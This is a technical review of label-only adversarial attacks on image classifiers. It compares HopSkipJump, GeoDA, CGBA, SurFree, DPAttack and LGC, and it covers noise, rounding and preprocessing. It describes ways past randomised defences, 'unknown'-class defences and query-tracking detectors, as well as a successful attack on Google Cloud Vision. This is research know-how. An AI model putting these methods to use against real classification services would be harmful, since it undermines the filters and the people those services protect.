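The paper's main text gives some of these distances at about a hundredth of this size, so only the ratios are reliable. With 5% noise, HopSkipJump's perturbation is 3.5 times as large as without noise. Repeating each query three times limits the increase to about a quarter, but even with repeats the perturbation more than doubles at 10% noise. PopSkipJump's perturbation grows by only 8% at 10% noise, and the attack uses less than half as many queries as HopSkipJump with repeats.

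The attacks received fewer misleading answers than these percentages suggest. In an untargeted attack, only one in nine random replacement labels makes an adversarial digit look correctly classified, because the others are also wrong. Most of the misleading answers therefore made correctly classified images look adversarial. This probably explains why the Boundary Attack collapsed, since it accepts a move as soon as the labels indicate an adversarial image. Even with three repeats, a walk of 27,500 decisions at 5% noise would include around a hundred of these false adversarial labels, and a single one can take the walk out of the adversarial region.

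### Do randomised defences hold?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that had been randomised in several ways. Three of these had been proposed as defences: switching off random parts of the network (dropout), adding Gaussian noise to the input, and randomly cropping and resizing the input. After the same number of iterations, PopSkipJump's perturbations were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the undefended networks. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

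That conclusion covers distance but not the number of queries. At high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries, so a randomised defence may still stop an attacker limited to 20,000. The distances also refer to points where the original label and the adversarial one are equally likely, so an attacker who submits such an image once may fail about half the time. With s = 1, an image that succeeds 88% of the time lies half a segment length further away.

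Much of PopSkipJump's advantage comes from its larger sampling radius. On classifiers that draw their label at random from the network's class probabilities, HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries to match PopSkipJump. Giving HopSkipJump the same radius greatly narrowed the gap, although PopSkipJump remained well ahead. The exact rule for choosing the sample size seems to matter less. On ordinary networks, HopSkipJump performed equally well for the same total number of queries when it used up to five times as many per estimate.

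### Why rounding ruins the estimate

At D = 10 on a 224 by 224 colour image, HopSkipJump's sampling radius changes a typical pixel value by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The brightness levels of an 8-bit image are 0.004 apart, which is about 23,000 times larger than that change. If the boundary point is a valid 8-bit image, every perturbed copy rounds back to it, so the attacker sends the same image 100 times and learns nothing about the normal.

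An attacker who keeps the unrounded values and lets the service round each query does little better. On average, a perturbation pushes only about five of the 150,528 values across a rounding threshold, and these come from the same few dozen values that started closest to a threshold. Even if the attacker learned the normal's components for those values perfectly, the cosine accuracy would be only about 0.013.

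Rounding does little harm to the binary search. After a step along the estimated normal, the far end of the segment has unrounded values, so different pixels reach their rounding thresholds at different points along it. A segment of length 10 passes through several hundred thousand different 8-bit images. About 20 queries are enough to find two neighbouring images on opposite sides of the boundary, typically differing by one brightness level in one value, so the remaining six queries of HopSkipJump's search give no further information.

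The estimate needs longer perturbations. At D = 10, even Holistic AI's radius of 1% of D changes a typical value by only a fifteenth of a brightness level. Moving every value up or down by one level gives a radius of 1.52, which is larger than HopSkipJump's median total perturbation of 0.84 on ImageNet after 20,000 queries. Changing only 1,000 values by one level, chosen at random for each query, reduces the radius to 0.12. On a flat boundary, this is about as accurate as using ordinary perturbations, as long as a few pixels don't dominate the normal.

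### What attacks do about rounding

Rounding only the final image is a smaller problem, but it can still make an attack fail. Bu, Duan and colleagues tested 20 public attack tools in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) and found that rounding to valid pixel values reduced the success rate of 14 of them. The Boundary Attack's success rate on 100 ImageNet images fell from 100% to 28%.

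If the boundary is flat, about half of the images should stay adversarial after rounding, because rounding is as likely to move them further into the adversarial region as out of it. A slight curve in the boundary could explain the greater loss. Rounding moves a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.44 in total but only about 0.001 along the normal, so even if the adversarial region were a ball with a radius of 150, only 28% of the images would stay adversarial. If the boundary is flat, moving the images another 0.003 into the adversarial region before rounding would keep almost all of them adversarial.

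Bu and colleagues also warn that Foolbox, a popular collection of attacks, by default adds a final binary search to attacks such as BIM. BIM uses the network's gradients and originally moved in whole brightness levels, so rounding did not affect it. The added search makes its step sizes uncontrollable. HopSkipJump ends with the same kind of search.

Attackers can instead round at the end of every iteration. In *RoBIC*, a robustness test that accepts only 8-bit images, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) found that this worked better for black-box attacks than rounding once at the end of the attack. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) rounds after every update in a different kind of attack and reports only slightly larger perturbations and query counts. But rounding once per iteration doesn't help if the service also rounds every perturbed image it receives in between. *Perceptual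 Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) notes that rounding or compression can erase an attack's small changes at every query.

Real services may also crop, resize or compress an image before classifying it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single such step made the best label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. They explain that these steps discard some changes to the input, so an attacker unaware of them wastes queries on changes that never reach the classifier. Knowing about the step can make an attack much more effective.

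### qFool on Google Cloud Vision

Despite these obstacles, Liu and colleagues fooled a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, in 2019. The service returned several tags with confidence scores for each image, but they used only the top tag. qFool changed the top tag of a dog picture from "dog like mammal" to "hair" with 1,500 queries, and the top tag of a flag picture from "flag" to "sky" with 500.

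Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change was 2.2 brightness levels for the dog and 0.4 for the flag. An 8-bit image can have a typical change of 0.4 levels if about 17% of its values change by one level and the rest stay the same. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they measured the change before or after rounding. qFool may handle rounding better than HopSkipJump because its feedback rule can make the noise larger.

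The demonstration shows that a label-only attack could work on a real service with few queries, but two successful examples are too few to estimate a success rate. The new tags may also be correct, since a dog has hair and a picture of a flag may well include sky. The attack may only have changed which of several correct tags came first.

### Adding an "unknown" class

Chen and colleagues suggest that a classifier could hinder label-only attacks by returning "unknown" for images it classifies with low confidence. They didn't test this idea, which would put a band of "unknown" results between the original label and the wrong ones.

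If the labels aren't random, the band still has sharp edges. An attacker who wants a wrong label can treat "unknown" as a failure and search for the far edge with the same binary search and normal estimate. The smallest successful perturbation would be larger, but finding it wouldn't necessarily take more queries. If "unknown" also serves the attacker's purpose, for example by making a filter ignore a banned picture, the attacker can search for the near edge instead, so the defence makes the attack easier.

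## Do later attacks do better by searching differently or by skipping the normal?

HopSkipJump finds smaller perturbations than GeoDA in some published tests and larger ones in others. The table gives median Euclidean perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. In the rows marked "subspace", GeoDA samples only low-frequency perturbations.

| Attack and test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
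|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, Rahmati and colleagues | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| HopSkipJump, Reza and colleagues | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA, full space, Rahmati and colleagues | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, subspace, Rahmati and colleagues | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GeoDA, subspace, Reza and colleagues | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| qFool, Rahmati and colleagues | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 |
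| Boundary Attack, Chen and colleagues | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Boundary Attack, Rahmati and colleagues | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |

After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median perturbation in its own paper is less than half that in the other two papers. Chen and colleagues used 100 images from ten randomly chosen classes, so a few easy classes could lower the median considerably. Rahmati and colleagues used 350 random images and Reza and colleagues used 1,000, and their HopSkipJump medians agree to within 8%.

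Different starting points are unlikely to explain the gap at 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues started by blending the source image with more and more noise until the label changed. But on a flat boundary, when an attack starts at 40r, the starting point contributes less than 1% of the final (r/D)², and the estimates of the normal contribute the rest. The Boundary Attack's final median is also nearly twice as large in the later test, which suggests harder images or different network weights. But at 5,000 queries the Boundary Attack did better in the later test, so the settings or the code probably differed too.

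It therefore makes sense to compare attacks only within one test, and even then the ranking can change with the number of queries. Reza and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT). On all four, GeoDA was ahead at 5,000 queries and HopSkipJump was ahead at 10,000. Rahmati and colleagues found GeoDA ahead throughout. The two tests' results for GeoDA's subspace version are within about 3% of each other at 1,000 queries but differ by a factor of 2.2 at 20,000, so the disagreement is mainly about how well GeoDA uses a large query budget.

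GeoDA may have done badly partly because of the size of its subspace. Reza and colleagues ran it with about 5,600 dimensions, which they describe as its default, and a small subspace limits how accurate the estimated normal can become. Subspace size can't be the whole explanation, because GeoDA also did badly in their CIFAR-10 test, where it sampled from the full space.

They also report the area under each curve of distance against queries, and GeoDA's area for ResNet-50 looks wrong. It is 129,362, about 50% larger than HopSkipJump's 86,531, even though GeoDA's median distances are smaller for the first several thousand queries. To reach that area, GeoDA's distance would have to average about 70 over the first 1,000 queries, compared with about 12 on VGG-16.

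qFool starts slowly in this comparison but finishes close to GeoDA, using only three iterations. GeoDA takes 14 iterations for 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump 42 and the Boundary Attack 800. Rahmati and colleagues point out that fewer iterations save time, because an attacker can send all the queries for one estimate in parallel.

Their table also lists two white-box attacks, DeepFool at 0.026 and Carlini–Wagner at 0.034. These values match squared distances calculated from the qFool paper's results, so they aren't comparable with the other entries.

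### Searching along a semicircle

CGBA, the attack by Reza and colleagues, estimates the normal in the same way as GeoDA but searches along a curve. The current boundary point and the estimated normal define a plane through the source image. In that plane, CGBA draws a semicircle from the boundary point to the source image, on the side towards which the normal points:

1. Query the point on the semicircle whose direction from the source image is 45 degrees from the current direction. If it is adversarial, try 67.5 degrees, then 78.75 degrees, and so on, until the original label returns.
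2. Search the arc between the current boundary point and the non-adversarial point by repeatedly halving the angle, until the two ends are at most 0.0001 apart.
3. Use the adversarial end as the next boundary point.

The semicircle ends at the source image, which has the correct label, so the label must change somewhere along it, however strongly the boundary curves. A search along the normal has no such guarantee. Every point on the semicircle is at most D from the source image, so an iteration can't make the perturbation longer. If the estimated normal points the wrong way, the search may return to the old boundary point, and the attacker has wasted only the queries spent on that iteration.

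On a flat boundary, the semicircle leads to the boundary point in the plane that is closest to the source image. The boundary crosses the plane in a straight line through the current boundary point, and the closest point on this line is the foot of the perpendicular from the source image. The lines from the foot to the source image and to the current boundary point meet at a right angle, so by the converse of Thales's theorem, the foot lies on the semicircle whose diameter joins those two points.

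The distance follows from the heights used earlier, which measure how far a vector extends along the true normal. A unit vector in the current direction has height r/D, and the estimated normal has height c. If the two are perpendicular, as they nearly are for a noisy estimate in a large space, the greatest height of any unit vector in the plane is √((r/D)² + c²). Dividing r by this height gives

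D_new = D/√(1 + a²), where a = cD/r.

With r = 1, D = 10 and c = 0.02, the new distance is 9.81, and the direction turns by 11.3 degrees. The search takes 18 queries.

HopSkipJump would get the same result if it took a step of the best length, but that length depends on c and r, which the attacker doesn't know. CGBA's semicircular search finds the right angle from the labels. Its advantage is small if HopSkipJump's step schedule already suits the problem, as in the earlier example that started at 40r. CGBA should help more when HopSkipJump starts close to the source image and its first steps are too long.

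### Why curved boundaries need a smaller turn

CGBA's authors demonstrate their search on the parabola from the section on curvature, where a search along the exact normal keeps returning to a distance of 2.83h. From the same boundary point, the semicircle leads to a point at distance 1.12h, which is 60% closer. (The printed equation has the wrong sign in its last term, but the solution is correct.)

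This example is a good argument against searching along the normal, but not against HopSkipJump, which finds the smallest perturbation here. HopSkipJump's first step from (2h, 2h) has length 2.83h and leads to (0, 4h). Its search back towards the source image then finds that smallest perturbation, (0, h).

The adversarial ball from the same section gives a similar result. With R = r = 1 and a boundary point at 50 degrees, the starting distance is 1.56. CGBA reduces it to 1.09 and HopSkipJump to 1.03. CGBA turns too far because its semicircle passes through the ball and comes out on the far side of the closest point.

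CGBA-H is a version of CGBA for sharply curved boundaries. It measures the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal, then turns by half that angle. If the point on the semicircle in the new direction isn't adversarial, the attack halves the angle again. Once it finds an adversarial point, it runs a binary search on the straight line from that point to the source image. In the ball example, this reduces the distance to 1.03, the same distance HopSkipJump reaches.

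On a flat boundary, CGBA-H misses some of the possible reduction because it tries only a few angles. When the best turn is small, it turns at least half that far and achieves at least three quarters of that reduction.

### The tangent to a hemisphere

The Tangent Attack (2021) keeps HopSkipJump's step and return but steps in a different direction. It constructs a hemisphere around the boundary point, on the adversarial side, and steps to the point where a line from the source image is tangent to it. Among all steps of the same length in the plane through the source image, the boundary point and the tangent point, this one changes the direction from the source image the most.

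The difference from HopSkipJump matters only when the steps are long. Suppose the estimated normal is noisy and nearly perpendicular to the current direction. In iteration 2, HopSkipJump's step length is 0.71D, and a step of that length turns the direction by 35 degrees if taken along the normal and by 45 degrees if taken along the tangent. By iteration 42, the steps are short enough that the two turns are nearly equal, at 8.8 and 8.9 degrees.

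The results fit this pattern. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, Reza and colleagues found the two attacks within about 5% of each other at every budget. In targeted attacks on ViT, the Tangent Attack's median was 19% smaller at 1,000 queries (49.82 against 61.84) but slightly larger at 20,000.

### Skipping the normal

SurFree, the 2021 attack by Maho and colleagues, skips estimating the normal. It picks a random direction, searches along a semicircle in the plane of that direction and the current one, then tries another random direction. Maho and colleagues argue that estimating the normal wastes queries, because the perturbation doesn't shrink until the estimate is finished.

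On a flat boundary, searching random directions and estimating the normal make similar progress. A random direction has an average squared cosine of about 1/d with the normal, so searching along it on the correct side adds about 1/d to (r/D)². An estimated normal adds c², which is about 2B/(πd) for B queries, or 0.64/d per query. One random direction therefore adds about as much as 1.6 queries spent estimating the normal. This ratio holds for any number of dimensions, and also if both attacks sample from the same subspace.

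SurFree has to find which side of each random direction is adversarial by trying one side and then, if necessary, the other. This takes at least 1.5 queries on average, before any search for a good angle. SurFree can therefore gain almost no advantage on a flat boundary unless the other attack also uses many queries on its searches. CGBA's first estimate takes only 30 queries and the search that follows takes about 18, so it uses 2.5 queries for each 1/d that it adds. Later, when an estimate takes around 300 queries, this falls to about 1.7.

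This calculation leaves out an advantage that random directions have on a curved boundary. SurFree moves to a new boundary point after a few queries, while an attack that estimates the normal stays at the old point until it has collected all its labels.

The Triangle Attack (2022) also avoids estimating the normal. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, it repeatedly forms a triangle from the source image and two consecutive adversarial images. Because the sides of a triangle are proportional to the sines of the opposite angles, an attacker can choose angles that put the new image closer to the source than the current one, then query the classifier to check whether the new image is adversarial.

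### Did CGBA settle the dispute?

Reza and colleagues write that their results refute the claim that skipping normal estimation is more efficient. They gave every attack the same random starts and tested each network on 1,000 images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 image pairs for targeted ones. AHA (2021), another attack in their comparison, draws random samples around the average of its earlier queries. The table shows the median distances for ResNet-50.

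| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 63.09 | 7.87 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | – | – |
| AHA | – | – | – | 56.55 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 5.38 |
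| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 4.03 |

CGBA and CGBA-H, which estimate the normal, produce the smallest perturbations, but SurFree also does clearly better than HopSkipJump without estimating it. The ranking must therefore depend on more than whether an attack estimates the normal.

The attacks also sampled from spaces of different sizes. CGBA used a low-frequency subspace of 9,408 dimensions, SurFree used one of 37,632, and HopSkipJump used the full 150,528. CGBA uses fewer queries for each estimate (30√t in iteration t, against HopSkipJump's 100√t), so it fits roughly 95 iterations into 20,000 queries, where HopSkipJump fits 42. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the semicircular search.

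The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because every attack sampled from the full space.

| Attack | PreActResNet-18, 1,000 queries | PreActResNet-18, 20,000 | WRN-40, 1,000 | WRN-40, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.531 | 0.140 | 0.739 | 0.123 |
| SurFree | 0.428 | 0.140 | 0.493 | 0.119 |
| CGBA | 0.409 | 0.135 | 0.498 | 0.115 |

CGBA's perturbations are 23% and 33% smaller than HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, but only 4% and 7% smaller at 20,000. SurFree and CGBA are close throughout. On small images, skipping normal estimation does little harm, and the search path matters mainly at the beginning.

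A smaller test on 100 ImageNet images used more similar sampling spaces, and both attacks sampled from 56% of the dimensions. At 1,000 queries, SurFree led with a median of 8.93 to CGBA's 10.49. CGBA led from 2,500 queries onwards, and at 10,000 its median was 1.19 to SurFree's 1.62. This is the best evidence for estimating the normal, because a smaller subspace doesn't explain CGBA's lead. It also fits the calculation above, in which CGBA's estimates become more efficient as they get larger.

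CGBA gains much more from a smaller subspace than SurFree does. Going from 56% to 6% of the dimensions reduced CGBA's perturbation from 10.49 to 5.29 at 1,000 queries and by 26% at 10,000, while SurFree's perturbations became slightly larger. On a flat boundary both attacks should gain equally, so something else limits SurFree in the smaller space. SurFree's values with a quarter of the dimensions are identical to those in the 1,000-image test, so they may have been copied from it instead of measured on the smaller set of images.

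The other attacks that don't estimate a normal eventually stop improving much. The Triangle Attack is close to CGBA at 1,000 queries but improves by only 24% over the next 19,000. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, AHA is ahead of HopSkipJump until at least 15,000 queries and behind at 20,000. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, AHA's targeted median stays at 1.053 from 7,500 queries onwards, while HopSkipJump reaches 0.252. Random trials that each use few queries seem to work well at small budgets, but of these three attacks only SurFree keeps improving substantially.

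In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA does worse than HopSkipJump up to 7,500 queries and better from 10,000. The CGBA paper attributes this to the strongly curved target regions described earlier, which look flatter as the attack gets closer. CGBA-H does better than HopSkipJump at all query budgets on ImageNet.

All these tests come from the CGBA paper itself. BlackboxBench, the 2023 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, comes from a different group but doesn't settle the dispute. It ranked CISA first among label-only attacks, but CISA uses a surrogate network, so its success could come from that network's information rather than from the way it searches.

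### Weighting the normal, or flipping signs

Recent attacks still take both approaches. TtBA (2025) estimates the normal and adds a weighted copy of it to the current direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that TtBA uses a "two-third" rule for the update and checks the curvature to escape local minima, and describes it as more efficient than other attacks based on the normal.

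The flat boundary suggests why such a rule could work. Suppose the attacker finds the largest weight at which the boundary is no farther away than before, then uses two thirds of it. If a is small, the largest weight is about 2a, so the attacker uses about 4a/3. This is slightly more than the best weight, a, but still achieves 89% of the possible reduction in distance. The attacker can apply this rule without knowing c or r.

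*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, introduces DPAttack, which doesn't estimate the normal. It searches under the maximum norm, so the attacker only has to choose the signs of the changes. An earlier attack, RayS, starts with all signs positive, flips them in halves, quarters and then smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Its successor ADBA saves queries by comparing two possible flips at the same distance instead of measuring the exact distance for each.

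DPAttack changes both the starting signs and the blocks:

1. Split the source image into small squares, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and measure how much each frequency varies between squares.
2. Draw random noise with the same variation at each frequency, convert it back into an image and keep only the signs.
3. Group neighbouring values with the same sign, and flip these groups instead of fixed blocks.

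Constructing the noise takes no queries, but finding the boundary in that direction does. On ImageNet, the grouping reduces about 150,000 signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 groups, depending on the size of the squares.

The paper's first theorem shows why a sign search needs this kind of structure. It bounds the number of random sign vectors an attacker must guess to find one with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses for a 50% chance of success. (The paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is about 195.) The bound is loose, and about 46 million guesses should be enough for a typical gradient. But HopSkipJump's estimator reaches an average cosine of 0.1 with 49 queries on a flat boundary, because it combines the random vectors instead of keeping the best one.

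### What DPAttack's curvature data show

The same paper compares starting directions on ResNet-50. The table gives medians, with "random image" meaning a picture from another class.

| Start | Largest change per value | Euclidean distance | Curvature as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.341 | 46.7 | 49,404 |
| Random image | 0.364 | 54.2 | 47,068 |
| RayS | 0.533 | 150.1 | 45,454 |
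| ADBA | 0.339 | 121.2 | 33,592 |
| DPAttack | 0.069 | 26.1 | 54,743 |

DPAttack's starting point is about five times closer than Gaussian noise under the maximum norm, but the Euclidean distance shrinks by less than half. For an attack like HopSkipJump, this would save only about 240 queries on a flat boundary with r = 1, so it matters mostly at very small query budgets.

The paper counts higher curvature as an advantage because it associates it with faster optimisation, whereas GeoDA assumes low curvature. However, the two measures can't be the same. In GeoDA, κ is the inverse of a radius in image space, and its product with the distance r must be below 1. If the reported curvature of 54,743 were measured this way, the boundary would bend with a radius of about 0.00002, and κr would be about 1.4 million at a distance of 26.1. Attacks that treat the boundary as locally flat could hardly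 work on such a network, so these values don't tell us whether GeoDA's assumption holds.

RayS and ADBA both start with all signs positive, so their starting points should be equally far from the source image. The table, however, gives distances of 0.533 and 0.339, which suggests that the two programs measured distance differently.

The case for copying the image's own frequencies is also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a strong correlation between how much a frequency varies in clean images and how sensitive the network is to noise at that frequency. For brightness, where the networks are most sensitive, the correlation is 0.81 on a ViT but 0.03 on ResNet-50, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. DPAttack's starting point still works well on ResNet-50, so the benefit may come just from using smooth perturbations.

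The paper reports higher success rates than earlier attacks, especially with few queries, on networks that include CLIP and commercial services. It also reports that Blacklight, a defence that tracks earlier queries, detected none of its attacks. Attacks that estimate the normal may have more trouble with such defences because they send hundreds of nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that a service could treat many similar queries as a sign of fraud.

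### Moving the search into an autoencoder

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, from May 2026, combines CGBA's search with an autoencoder, which uses an encoder to compress an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder to reconstruct the image from them. The attack, LGC, estimates the normal and follows the semicircle in the compressed space. For each query, it decodes the new point, subtracts the decoded version of the source image, and adds the difference to the original source image. The subtraction removes errors that appear in both decoded images, such as lost texture.

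The LGC paper also claims that this construction doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, from k to as many as 2k. Its theorem concerns the differences between all possible pairs of decoded images. In an actual attack, one image in every pair is always the decoded source image, so the differences still have at most k dimensions. Extra dimensions therefore can't explain LGC's success.

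In the compressed space, CGBA guarantees only that the distance between the compressed images can't increase. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the distance between the actual images can still increase.

The LGC paper compares the attacks by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, where 1 means identical. The table gives average values for ImageNet images and ResNet-50.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
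|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.546 | 0.936 | 0.449 | 0.726 |
| CGBA | 0.682 | 0.892 | 0.373 | 0.326 |
| CGBA-H | 0.658 | 0.874 | 0.506 | 0.634 |
| LGC | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.701 | 0.960 |

In untargeted attacks, LGC is far ahead at 1,000 queries, but its lead shrinks as the other attacks improve with more queries. In targeted attacks, it still has a large lead at 10,000 queries. The autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, also worked for attacks on photographs of places and faces.

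The results for CGBA are suspicious, however. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, its images' similarity to the source image falls from 0.373 to 0.326 as the number of queries grows, although its search can't increase the distance. Reza and colleagues found that CGBA's median targeted distance on ResNet-50 fell from 78.99 to 17.26 over the same range of queries. In LGC's own test on ViT, CGBA's similarity rose from 0.412 to 0.841. The ResNet-50 run therefore probably stalled or used unsuitable settings.

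By 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump has also overtaken CGBA and CGBA-H here, contrary to the ranking by distance in CGBA's paper. The results don't directly contradict each other, because structural similarity and Euclidean distance can rank attacks differently, but an independent rerun hasn't confirmed CGBA's advantage on ResNet-50. The LGC paper's introduction claims that, for targeted attacks on this network, its perturbations are six times smaller than those of earlier methods, which would be an overstatement if the comparison relies on the stalled runs.

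Targeted LGC may also need more than labels. It first encodes a picture of the target class, adjusted for the autoencoder's errors, but the decoded result sometimes falls outside that class. The attack then changes the compressed image with up to 50 gradient steps that reduce a classification loss. The description of this step leaves out which network supplies the gradients. If it is the network under attack, the attacker needs white-box access to start.
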